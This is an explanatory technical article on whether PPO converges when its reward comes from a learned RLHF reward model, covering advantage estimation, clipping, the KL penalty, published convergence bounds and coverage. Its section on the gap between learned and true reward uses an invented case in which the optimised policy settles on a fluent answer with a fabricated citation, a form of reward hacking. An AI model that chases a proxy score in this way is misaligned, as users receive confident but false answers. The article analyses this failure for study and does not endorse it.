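# Convergence of PPO when the reward comes from a learned model

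## What does PPO optimise when the reward is learned, and what would convergence mean?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to favour whatever earned more. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, where a program computes the reward.

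Language models are a harder case, because no program can compute how good an answer to an open question is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare answers, fit a second model to their choices, and use that model's scores as the reward for PPO. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early example, on summaries and story continuations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which were trained in the same way to follow general instructions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), PPO became the dominant optimiser in early large-scale RLHF systems.

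### The two rewards

Each round of training starts with a prompt x drawn from some distribution of prompts. The policy π is the model being trained, treated as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. It samples a response y, and the reward model returns one number for the pair (x, y). PPO then adjusts the policy's parameters θ so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

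Two different scores are in play. The true reward r\*(x, y) expresses what people actually want from a response, and nobody can compute it directly. The learned reward r̂(x, y) is the reward model's output. Averaging each over prompts and over the policy's own responses gives two objectives:

J\*(π) = E[ r\*(x, y) ]  and  Ĵ(π) = E[ r̂(x, y) ], with y sampled from π(· | x).

PPO works on Ĵ. The people running it care about J\*.

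Treating r\* as a single well-defined function is an idealisation, because annotators differ and their judgements can miss what matters. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and the labelers liked the results. The team suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, a reward model could fit those labelers' choices perfectly and still miss what a reader wants from a summary. The theory leaves this problem out and treats r\* as the function that generated the human choices.

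### Fitting r̂ to comparisons

The usual link between r\* and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ as a function of the difference in their scores:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ( r\*(x, y) − r\*(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a coin flip. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. To fit r̂, developers collect pairs in which a labeler preferred y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser) and minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of those choices:

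Loss(r̂) = − E[ log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ) ].

A pair contributes about 0.13 to the loss if the model orders it correctly with a margin of 2, and about 2.13 if the model orders it incorrectly by the same margin.

For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 pairs. The resulting reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose rankings trained them 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which labelers agreed with each other, about 73%. They differ slightly from strict ranking accuracy, which is the share of response pairs that r̂ orders as r\* does, because human choices are noisy and so only imperfect evidence of r\*.

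The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant b(x) for each prompt x. Adding these constants changes Ĵ(π) by the average of b(x) for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The InstructGPT team removed the ambiguity by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The distance between r̂ and r\* is meaningful only once these constants are fixed.

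### From a score to a gradient

PPO belongs to the policy gradient methods, which climb the objective by following its slope in the parameters. The slope of Ĵ has a convenient form. For one prompt, Ĵ is the sum over responses of π(y | x) r̂(x, y), and since ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇Ĵ(θ) = E[ r̂(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ].

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so one can estimate it from the reward model's scores without differentiating the reward model. The resulting update raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score.

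Gradient estimates based on raw scores are noisy. If every response scores between 7 and 8, each sample strongly increases its own probability, and only the small differences between these increases distinguish better responses from worse ones. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt removes most of this noise. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of that constant sum is zero. The natural baseline is the policy's average score. Subtracting it gives the advantage, which is how much better a response or token scores than the policy's average at that point.

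PPO implementations for language models work token by token. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) sets out the standard notation, in which the state sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token yₜ, and the only reward comes at the end of the response. Let V(sₜ) be the expected final score if the current policy finishes the response from that prefix. Because appending a token is deterministic, the advantage of a token in mid-response is V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). If the expected score is 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, the token's advantage is 0.3.

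Nobody has V exactly. PPO trains a further network, the critic, to estimate it, and computes the advantages from those estimates. The usual formula comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Write δₜ for the critic's change of estimate at token t (at the last token, the actual score minus the critic's last estimate). Without discounting, which is the normal choice for language models, the advantage estimate is

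Âₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the sum collapses to r̂(x, y) − V(sₜ), with the critic's estimate in place of V. There a wrong critic acts only as a poor baseline, so the gradient estimate stays correct on average but noisy. At smaller λ the noise falls and the critic's errors leak into the direction of the update. The 2015 paper is blunt about the danger: even with unlimited data, this kind of bias can keep an algorithm from converging, or bring it to rest at a point that is not even a local optimum. Any convergence proof for PPO therefore has to assume something about the critic or prove it.

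### One cycle of PPO

A plain policy gradient method takes one step on each batch of samples and then discards the batch. Sampling from a large model takes a lot of compute, so PPO takes several steps on each batch.

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy, π_old. Draw a batch of prompts and sample responses from π_old.
2. Score each finished response with r̂.
3. Run the critic over every prefix and compute the advantage estimates Âₜ.
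4. Take several minibatch gradient steps on the clipped objective below, holding the batch and the advantages fixed.
5. Fit the critic to the observed scores by squared error (most implementations interleave this with step 4), discard the batch, and start again with the updated policy as π_old.

Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one to four gradient steps per batch is common.

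After the first gradient step the policy no longer matches the one that produced the data. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio ρₜ(θ) = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ), which starts at 1 and measures how much more or less likely each sampled token has become. The objective, usually under the name PPO-Clip, is

L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜ(θ) Âₜ , clip(ρₜ(θ), 1 − c, 1 + c) Âₜ ) ].

The clip function limits the ratio to the interval from 1 − c to 1 + c, where the clip range c is typically 0.2.

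To illustrate the effect of the minimum, suppose c = 0.2 and a sampled token's probability has risen from 0.10 under π_old to 0.13, so the ratio is 1.3.

With an advantage of +2, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, which small changes in θ don't affect, so this token contributes no gradient. The policy has already made this good token 30% more likely, and raising its probability further on the same sample would not increase the objective.

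With an advantage of −2, the unclipped term is −2.6 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient is nonzero and clipping does not weaken it. The token has become more likely despite its negative advantage, and the update reduces its probability.

Conversely, at a ratio of 0.7 the gradient is zero for a negative advantage but not for a positive one. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only for samples whose ratio has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours.

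Clipping does not guarantee that the policy stays near π_old, so proofs that need this usually have to assume it separately. All tokens share the same parameters, and gradient steps for other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio well past 1.2. Clipping still helps a great deal in practice. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with c = 0.2, while the same method without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39. The second average was negative because performance collapsed on one task.

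At the start of each cycle the ratio is 1, so the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one. If the advantages are accurate, the first step is an ordinary policy gradient step. PPO is harder to analyse than gradient ascent mostly because of the later steps in each cycle.

### The KL penalty

RLHF systems usually add a second restraint. They keep a frozen reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and charge the policy for departing from it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's own responses, which is zero when the two distributions agree. The KL-penalised objective is

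Ĵ_β(π) = Ĵ(π) − β E[ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ],

where the weight β sets the price. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. Training code typically subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token, so that the PPO cycle runs as before on a modified score.

The reference policy π_ref, which is easily confused with the old policy π_old, stays fixed for the whole run and changes what the best policy is, which has a known closed form. The old policy is updated every cycle and affects only the path that optimisation takes. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly because labelers had compared responses from a particular range of models, and they wanted to keep the policy in the region where r̂ was still valid. This is a concern about coverage, meaning how much probability a policy or dataset gives to the responses that matter, especially the best ones.

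### What "converges" can mean

Practitioners often say that a run has converged when the reward curve goes flat. The curve plots the average learned reward of recent batches, which is an estimate of Ĵ. A flat curve is weak evidence of convergence because the learning rate may have decayed to nearly zero, or the critic's errors may be cancelling the signal. Even a proof that every update improves the score would not show that the optimiser reaches a stationary point. For example, if an objective rises with slope 1 from 0 to 1, an optimiser that starts at 0 and moves by 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16, and so on, improves the score at every step but levels off at 0.5, where the slope is still 1. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the two results separately for a PPO variant in robot-style control. One theorem gives steady improvement, and another,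 with further conditions, gives convergence to a stationary point.

In much of the mathematical literature on PPO, convergence means reaching a stationary point, a setting of the parameters at which the gradient of the objective is zero. This is compatible with a terrible policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, scoring 1 and 0, and the policy's single parameter is the log-odds of the better one. If p is the probability of the better response, then Ĵ = p and the gradient is p(1 − p). The gradient has the same value, about 0.001, at p = 0.999, where the policy is nearly perfect, and at p = 0.001, where it is nearly useless, so the size of the gradient alone cannot distinguish the two policies.

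Global optimality is the stronger claim that the policy reaches the highest objective value any policy can reach. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reviews policy gradient theory and notes that such results rest on strong assumptions about the policy class, such as a separate parameter for every state and action. Language models don't have this structure, because their parameters are shared across all prompts.

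Convergence theorems also differ in which policy they describe. Training produces a sequence of policies, or iterates. The main deterministic theorem of Döring and colleagues bounds the smallest squared gradient in the sequence, which is a best-iterate guarantee. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average squared gradient over the run, which equals the expected value at an iterate picked at random. Neither result shows that the gradient is small at the final policy. If a run of 1,000 steps has a squared gradient of 0.001 at the first 999 and of 1 at the last, the average is about 0.002.

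These guarantees can differ for actual algorithms. For one learning rule in simple two-player games, *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (2025) proves that the best iterate approaches equilibrium at a polynomial rate while a random iterate does not. Earlier work had shown that the last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly. This is a reason not to infer one guarantee from another, but it isn't evidence that PPO behaves the same way, since PPO on a fixed reward has no opponent.

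In practice, developers deploy a particular checkpoint, generally from near the end of the run or chosen by its score on held-out prompts. They cannot identify the best iterate in the theorem's sense, because no one measures the exact gradient of Ĵ at every step. They cannot average the iterates instead, because averaging neural networks is intractable, as *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) points out.

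### The right answer to the wrong problem

All of this concerns Ĵ. Proofs about PPO assume a fixed, typically bounded reward function and do not depend on where it came from. Su and colleagues, whose motivating example is language-model training, assume that the reward model stays fixed during training. Such a theorem applies to r̂ as it would to any other score, so it does not establish anything about r\*.

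A small invented case shows how far apart the two can be. One prompt has three possible responses.

| Response | True reward r\* | Learned reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: careful and correct | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B: correct but incomplete | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C: fluent, with an invented citation | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Suppose PPO succeeds in the strongest sense, with its last iterate globally optimal for Ĵ. The policy then gives response C every time, so Ĵ is at its maximum of 1.0 while J\* is 0.1. If the optimiser had stalled at A, the policy would have scored worse on Ĵ but far better on J\*. True reward can also fall during training while learned reward rises.

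If the reward model is corrected so that C scores 0.2, the learned reward is within 0.1 of the true reward everywhere, and the best policy for Ĵ is also the best for J\*. If PPO then stalls at B, the true reward is 0.6 when 0.9 was available, and this shortfall comes from the optimisation rather than the reward model.

A claim that PPO "converges" on a learned reward leaves two quantities unspecified. The first is the optimisation gap, which is the highest Ĵ that any policy can reach minus the Ĵ of the trained policy. It depends on step sizes, clipping, the critic and the policy class, and it would exist even with a perfect reward. The second is the reward error ε, which is the largest value of |r̂(x, y) − r\*(x, y)| over all prompts and responses, with the free constant for each prompt chosen to minimise that value. This error depends on the comparisons and on how the reward model generalises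 from them, and more PPO steps on the same r̂ will not reduce it.

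## Does PPO converge at all when the reward function is fixed?

PPO converges in a limited sense when r̂ is fixed. It is then an optimisation method for Ĵ, and several theorems show that it brings the gradient of Ĵ close to zero. How close depends on an error floor that longer training does not lower, and the proofs rely on assumptions that large neural networks may not satisfy. The proofs start from the standard argument for gradient ascent and then bound how far PPO departs from it.

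### The argument for gradient ascent

Suppose Ĵ is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. Then a step from θ to θ + ηg, with step size η and direction g, changes the objective by at least

Ĵ(θ + ηg) − Ĵ(θ) ≥ η ∇Ĵ(θ)·g − (L/2) η² |g|².

Gradient ascent sets g = ∇Ĵ(θ). As long as η is at most 1/L, the curvature term cancels at most half of the gain, so

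Ĵ(θ + ηg) − Ĵ(θ) ≥ (η/2) |∇Ĵ(θ)|².

Each step gains at least half the step size times the squared gradient norm. The gains cannot add up to more than Δ₀, the highest achievable Ĵ minus its starting value. After n steps, therefore,

average of |∇Ĵ|² ≤ 2Δ₀ / (ηn).

With Δ₀ = 1 and η = 0.01, for instance, the average is at most 0.01 after 20,000 steps. The sum is valid only because every step increases the same function, so these proofs require a fixed reward.

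PPO follows a direction g = ∇Ĵ + b, where b is an error. The same calculation then gives

Ĵ(θ + ηg) − Ĵ(θ) ≥ (η/2) |∇Ĵ(θ)|² − (η/2) |b|²,

and the bound on the average squared gradient grows by the average of |b|². Most of the work in a convergence proof for PPO goes into bounding b.

### Where PPO's errors come from

Sample reuse is one source of error in PPO's gradient. An exact correction for an outdated batch would multiply the probability ratios of all tokens up to the current one and use the current policy's advantages. PPO uses only the current token's ratio and the old advantages, because the full product is very noisy and computing new advantages would require new samples.

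A small example shows the size of this error. Suppose a response has two tokens and scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. Let the parameters be p, the probability that the first token is right, and q, the probability that the second is right given that the first is. Then Ĵ = pq, and its gradient is (q, p). If the samples come from an old policy with probabilities p₀ and q₀, PPO's unclipped objective has gradient (q₀, p₀). The two gradients differ by (q − q₀, p − p₀), and the length of this difference equals the distance the parameters have moved since sampling.

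Clipping makes the objective non-smooth, because a token's gradient can drop abruptly to zero at the edge of the clip range. The argument above therefore does not apply to the clipped objective. The proofs instead use the smoothness of Ĵ and count the effect of clipping as part of b.

Each policy update changes the expected scores the critic has to predict, and the critic's errors distort the next policy update. The policy and critic also train on the same batch repeatedly, so their errors depend on that data.

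### An early proof that keeps the clipping

*On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Jin, Li and Wang, 2024) proves convergence for a version of PPO that uses clipping and takes several steps per cycle. The proof writes each step as the policy gradient at the start of the cycle plus two errors, one from the samples that clipping removes and the other from the change in the policy's derivatives since the cycle began.

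The hard part of the proof is bounding how often clipping happens. The proof does this using the smoothness of the policy's probabilities, which limits how fast the square root of a probability can change. For a token with probability 0.25 to reach a ratio of 1.2, the square root must rise from 0.5 to about 0.548. For a token with probability 0.0001, the required rise is only about 0.001, roughly a fiftieth as much. So in a few small steps, only rare tokens can reach the clipping limit, and the smaller the steps, the rarer a token must be to reach it.

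Their theorem combines all errors in sampling and in the advantage estimates into one quantity, φ. The squared gradient repeatedly falls to a constant times φ or lower. If φ is zero and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/n, the gradient tends to zero with probability one. This result applies to the last iterate, unlike most of the later bounds. But the theorem gives no estimate of φ, so it doesn't show how much a learned critic weakens the guarantee.

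### Extra steps as biased gradient steps

The analysis by Döring and colleagues, from February 2026, treats each cycle as one true policy gradient step followed by extra steps that cost no new samples and become less reliable as the cycle goes on. Its central result bounds the bias of those steps:

|∇Ĵ(θ) − g(θ, θ_old)| ≤ R |θ − θ_old|,

where g is the expected clipped PPO gradient computed with exact advantages. The bias starts at zero and grows at most in proportion to the distance from the policy that produced the samples, as in the two-token example. The proof rests on two observations. The gap between g and the true gradient arises because the new policy visits different prefixes from the old one, and the distribution over prefixes can only shift as fast as the policy does.

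The constant R depends on T, the maximum number of tokens in a response, on r_max, the largest absolute reward at any step, and on Π, the largest norm of ∇log π(y | s) for any token. Without discounting, their estimates combine to

R = 2Π² r_max ( T⁴ + T² (1 + 1/c) ).

At 500 tokens, T⁴ is about 6 × 10¹⁰. A reward that comes only at the end of the response would remove one factor of T, leaving about 10⁸, which is still very large.

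The convergence rate now follows from the ascent argument. Let G be an upper bound on the length of g. After e steps of a cycle the policy has moved at most eηG, so the bias is at most eηRG. Summing the squared biases over N cycles of K steps each gives

smallest |∇Ĵ|² ≤ 2Δ₀ / (ηNK) + (1/6) η² (K − 1)(2K − 1) R² G².

At K = 1 the second term disappears and the formula is the ordinary rate for gradient ascent. As the number of steps per cycle grows, the bound first falls and then rises. With invented values of Δ₀ = R = G = 1, η = 0.01 and N = 1,000 cycles, it is 0.20 for one step per cycle, 0.05 for four, about 0.02 for fourteen and 0.33 for a hundred.

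Reusing samples helps when the step size is much smaller than 1/L, which is usually the case because nobody knows L for a real network. The extra steps then make up for the small step size without requiring new samples. When the step size is already ideal, extra steps can be wasted. For the function −x², gradient ascent with the best step size reaches the maximum in one step, and any further biased step can only move away from it. With enough cycles, the ideal step size without reuse also has the better general bound, which falls as 1/N, while the best bound with reuse falls as N^(−2/3).

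### Adding samples, minibatches and an imperfect critic

In practice, PPO estimates its gradients from samples. The main theorem of Döring and colleagues covers this case, including the common practice of making several passes through the batch and shuffling it before each one. K is now the number of passes per cycle, m is the number of minibatches per pass, D is the number of tokens in the batch, and W is the vocabulary size. The step size times the number of updates in a cycle is h = ηKm. If η is at most 1/(Lm), the expected squared gradient at the pass start where it is smallest is at most the sum of six terms.

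| Term | Source | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| 2Δ₀ / (Nh) | distance left to climb | more cycles |
| 6(7B₁² + L²) G² h² | gradients change as the policy moves | smaller h |
| 42 B₂² c^(2−2p) (WΠGh)^(2p) | probability ratios drift within the clip range | smaller h |
| 42 B₂² (WΠGh / c)^q | clipping removes samples | smaller h or a wider clip range |
| 12σ² / D | sampling noise | larger batches |
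| 12T²Π²δ² | systematic error in the advantage estimates | better advantage estimates |

Here p and q are any numbers between 0 and 1, σ² measures the sampling noise, and B₁ and B₂ are constants proportional to T and to the largest advantage estimate, A_max. The bound G on the gradient's length is now T(1 + c)ΠA_max. The same six terms also bound the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen pass start. If h shrinks roughly as N^(−1/2), the first four terms fall at close to that rate. The last two don't depend on N, and a larger batch affects only the noise term.

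That makes δ important, and its definition is milder than the paper's main text suggests. The main text calls it a uniform estimation bias, which sounds like a limit on the error at every prefix. The formal assumption in the appendix is

E[ | E[ Âₜ | sₜ, yₜ ] − Aₜ(sₜ, yₜ) |² ] ≤ δ²,

where Aₜ is the true advantage and the outer average runs over the prefixes and tokens that the policy itself produces. Random noise in Âₜ doesn't count, because the inner average removes it. Large errors in rare places are also acceptable. Estimates that are off by 1 on 1% of visited tokens and exact elsewhere give δ = 0.1. The word "uniform" applies to the parameters and token positions, since the bound must hold for every θ and every t.

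The definition is too strict in one respect. At λ = 1, the critic's errors do not bias the gradient, but the assumption still includes them, so the theorem's floor stays positive.

All these advantages are defined under r̂, so a critic that predicts r̂ perfectly has δ = 0, even if r̂ is a bad reward model. One can also read δ as an error in the reward itself, but that claim needs its own argument.

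### Policy and critic together

The δ in this theorem is an assumption about the critic. In October 2026, Su and colleagues replaced this assumption with an analysis in which the critic learns at the same time as the policy. Their algorithm collects N batches of B responses and makes K joint updates on each batch, for a total of M = NK updates (T in the paper). Before each update, it recomputes the advantages with the current critic. The policy then takes a step of size η along the clipped gradient, and the critic takes a step of size α towards the observed scores. The analysis also keeps the one-sided clipping of real PPO, whereas Döring and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues in their derivation, drop a token whenever its ratio leaves the clip range on either side.

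Let w be the critic's parameters and w_θ the best critic for policy θ. The theorem bounds both networks' errors, averaged over all M updates:

average E|∇Ĵ|² ≤ ( A₀ + 4F + 4aU + 4adσ² ) / (1 − χ)

average E|w − w_θ|² ≤ ( U + d(σ² + 2A₀ + 10F) ) / (1 − χ)

The objective here is the expected score divided by T. Without discounting, the quantities are as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
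| A₀ | 4(J_max − Ĵ(θ₀)) / (ηM) + 2Lησ² | distance left to climb, and noise in the policy updates |
| U | 4E₀ / (μαM) + 5ασ_c² / μ + 40E_B / μ² | critic's initial error, its noise, and the mismatch between its batch and the current policy |
| a | 4Π² L_V² (1 − λ^(T−1))² | how strongly critic errors distort the policy gradient |
| d | 40 L_w² η² / (μ²α²) | how far the critic lags behind a moving policy |
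| χ | 10ad, which must be below 1 | strength of the feedback between the two networks (ρ in the paper) |
| F | three parts, given below | bias floor |

J_max is an upper limit on the objective, E₀ is the critic's expected squared parameter error at the start, and σ² and σ_c² are the noise levels of the two kinds of update. The constant μ measures how sharply the critic's loss rises away from its minimum. L_V limits how fast the critic's predictions change with its parameters, and L_w limits how fast the best critic changes with the policy. E_B equals 8Q²ν + 4Q²Tκ, where Q bounds the critic's gradients, and ν and κ also appear in F. The theorem also requires η ≤ 1/(4L) and a similar upper limit on α.

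The factor 1/(1 − χ) describes a feedback loop in which critic errors distort the policy, and the policy's movement shifts the critic's target, which adds to the critic's error. At χ = 0.9 the loop multiplies every error in the bound by ten. Since χ is proportional to (η/α)², halving the policy's step size lowers χ to 0.225 and the multiplier to about 1.3. This supports letting the critic learn faster than the policy. The proof no longer works when χ exceeds 1, though training may still converge. At λ = 1, a and χ are both zero, so the critic's lag doesn't affect the policy bound.

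The bias floor F has three parts:

- Batch reuse: 16Π² A_max² ν / p_min²
- Policy drift: 8Π² A_max² κ (1 + √T)²
- Clipping: 8Π² A_max² κ (1 + 1/c)²

Here ν is the smaller of 1 and S/(4B), where S is the number of different combinations of prompt, complete response and score that can occur. Every token must have probability at least p_min under every policy in the run. The KL budget κ limits how far the policy may move, on average per token, from the one that produced the batch.

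For responses of 500 tokens and c = 0.2, the drift factor (1 + √T)² is about 546 and the clipping factor (1 + 1/c)² is 36, so drift contributes about fifteen times as much as clipping. Narrowing the clip range to 0.05 raises the clipping factor to 441, so a smaller clip range is not necessarily safer in this bound unless it also reduces κ.

The reuse term contains p_min because the clipping is one-sided and does not limit the gradient of a bad token whose ratio has risen. Döring and colleagues obtain their G by using two-sided clipping, which does limit this gradient, but their version then cannot correct a bad token that has already become 30% more likely.

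To remove the floor, Su and colleagues choose the settings according to the planned length of the run, M. The policy's step size shrinks as M^(−3/5) and the critic's as M^(−2/5). The KL budget shrinks at least as fast as M^(−2/5), and the batch size grows as M^(2/5). Both average errors then fall as M^(−2/5). This rate is slow, since reducing the squared gradient tenfold takes about 316 times as many updates and 3,160 times as many fresh responses.

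The list of assumptions is long:

- The reward mechanism stays fixed during training.
- The objective is smooth, the noise in the updates has limited variance, and Π is finite.
- The advantages have a limit A_max without any normalisation.
- The critic's loss is locally convex, and its best fit reproduces the true expected scores exactly.
- The KL budget holds at every update, for the true average over prefixes and not only for the average in the batch.

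Their experiments use small tabular problems to illustrate the mechanisms. On an eight-step chain with 64 updates per batch, critic errors caused about five times as much distortion through clipping with a slow critic as with a fast one. With 16 updates per batch, nothing reached the clip limit. These runs do not test the predicted rate.

None of the three analyses shows that clipping speeds up convergence. Clipping mostly makes the bounds worse, and its clearest benefit is that two-sided clipping limits step length. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* finds that the harm is small near the current policy. In its robot-control setting, with exact expectations and a Gaussian policy of fixed width, clipping changes the objective by an amount proportional to the squared distance moved, and the smallest squared gradient falls as 1/n over n iterations. *A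 Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a guarantee for PPO-Lite, a simplified method with KL regularisation, but its bound on the number of gradient steps assumes that clipping never becomes active.

### How informative are the bounds?

Döring and colleagues call their constants "huge" and recommend reading the theorem for its structure. The theorem is far from practical use, as a simple comparison shows. If the reward comes at the end of the response and lies between −1 and 1, the gradient of Ĵ is the average of r̂ times the sum of ∇log π over the T tokens. Each term of that sum has mean zero given the tokens before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and the sum's average squared length is at most TΠ². Hence |∇Ĵ|² is at most TΠ² for every policy, trained or not.

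The floor 12T²Π²δ² exceeds this trivial limit when δ is larger than 1/√(12T), which is 0.013 for 500 tokens. A critic with a systematic error of 2% of the maximum reward therefore makes the theorem uninformative, even without the other terms.

The bound of Su and colleagues does worse on the same test. With the score divided by T, the trivial limit is Π²/T, or 0.002Π² for 500 tokens. If A_max is 1, the drift part of 4F alone exceeds this limit once κ is above roughly 10⁻⁷ per token. The reuse term is even worse. A vocabulary of 50,000 makes S so large that ν is 1 for any possible batch, and it limits p_min to at most 1/50,000. A corollary replaces S with counts of states and actions, but in a language model, where a state is the whole prefix, those counts also grow exponentially with length.

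The bounds assume the worst case at every token, and actual errors partly cancel, so PPO's errors need not be this large. But nobody can put the settings of a real run into these formulas and get a useful number.

### Neural networks and good policies

Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO. One reason is that they assume the slope of the log-probability has an upper limit, Π. Jin and colleagues give the example of a policy with two weights, x and y, that chooses one of two actions with probability 1/(1 + e^(−xy)). At x = 0 both actions have probability 1/2 whatever y is, yet the slope of the log-probability in x is y/2, which has no upper limit. Networks with several layers multiply weights in the same way. Jin and colleagues therefore assume only that the probabilities are smooth. Their example does not meet this assumption either, although they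 say it does, because the slope of the probability itself at x = 0 is y/4, and a function that stays between 0 and 1 cannot be L-smooth if its slope is unlimited. Both assumptions hold if the weights stay within some bounded region during training, but the theorems do not prove that the weights will stay there.

Experiments with a different kind of policy show that this condition can matter. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained a Gaussian policy on a one-dimensional problem with a narrow peak of high reward and only noise elsewhere. The policy found the peak and narrowed around it, but after about ten iterations it drifted away and the reward fell. As a Gaussian narrows, ∇log π grows without limit for actions away from the mean, so a single sample can move the policy off the peak. Afterwards the policy was too narrow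 to find the peak again.

PPO can converge to a poor policy even when every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues also tested it on a choice among 100 actions. Half of the actions earned nothing, nearly all the others earned about 0.5, and one earned 1 on average. PPO settled on the 0.5 actions in about half of the runs. If the early batches miss the best action, PPO keeps making the mediocre ones more likely, and the best one becomes less and less likely to be sampled. By then the gradient is close to zero, so such a run would qualify as a success under a stationarity theorem. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, 15% of runs still got stuck. Proofs that PPO reaches the best policy need further conditions to exclude such cases.

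## When does PPO reach the best policy for the reward it is given?

PPO can reach the best policy for r̂ if the policy keeps giving the highest-scoring responses a reasonable probability throughout training. Some proofs assume this condition, and others change the algorithm so that it holds. The proofs cover only simplified variants of PPO, not PPO as developers run it on language models.

### How a bad policy can have a tiny gradient

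Consider a softmax policy for a single prompt. Each response y has its own parameter θ_y, its logit, and π(y) is proportional to exp(θ_y). The slope of Ĵ in each logit is

∂Ĵ/∂θ_y = π(y) ( r̂(y) − Ĵ ).

In the earlier example of two responses that score 1 and 0, if the policy gives the bad response a probability of 0.999999, then Ĵ is 0.000001, almost the worst possible value, and the gradient has length 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. Gradient ascent with a step size of 1 needs about 500,000 steps to raise the good response's probability to one half.

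The factor π(y) causes the delay. The policy learns only from its own samples, and this policy produces the good response once in a million attempts. Imitation learning avoids this problem because, if someone supplied the good response as a demonstration, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its own logit would be close to 1.

### Coverage links the gradient to the optimisation gap

The same formula shows when a small gradient does imply a good policy. In the logit of the best response, the slope is π(y_best) times the optimisation gap. A gradient is at least as long as any one of its components, so

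Ĵ_max − Ĵ(π) ≤ |∇Ĵ| / π(y_best).

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.4 and the true gap is almost 1. With many prompts the inequality becomes

Ĵ_max − Ĵ(π) ≤ k · max( π_opt / π ) · |∇Ĵ|,

where π_opt is the best policy and the maximum runs over all prompts and responses. If every response to every prompt has its own logit, k is at most the square root of the number of prompts. Neural networks share parameters between prompts, so contributions from different prompts can cancel in the gradient, and the inequality need not hold for them.

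The coefficient max(π_opt/π) measures how well the policy covers the best responses. If the policy gives each best response a probability of at least 0.1, the coefficient is at most 10, and a tiny gradient means the policy is nearly optimal. If it gives one of them a probability of 10⁻⁶, the coefficient is a million, and the gradient would have to be extremely small to imply the same.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, which Audrey Huang and colleagues published in November 2026, uses an average instead of a maximum. Its coverage number is

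C_π = E[ 1 / π(best responses to x | x) ],

which is the expected number of attempts the policy needs to produce a best response, averaged over prompts. Lower numbers are better. The number for the base model, the model before reinforcement learning, also limits the cost of a method that needs no training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. It misses the best responses with probability at most C_base/N, so for C_base = 6 it needs at most 600 responses per prompt to succeed 99% of the time. Training should ideally not cost vastly more than this number suggests.

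### From coverage to a convergence rate

With exact gradients and a small enough step size η, each step of gradient ascent gains at least (η/2)|∇Ĵ|². Let p be the lowest probability that any best response has at any point in the run. Combining the two inequalities gives

optimisation gap after t steps ≤ 2k² / (η p² t).

The error falls as 1/t, but the constant contains 1/p². With k = η = 1, the bound is 200/t for p = 0.1 and 2 × 10¹²/t for p = 10⁻⁶. Nobody knows p before the run because it depends on the path training takes.

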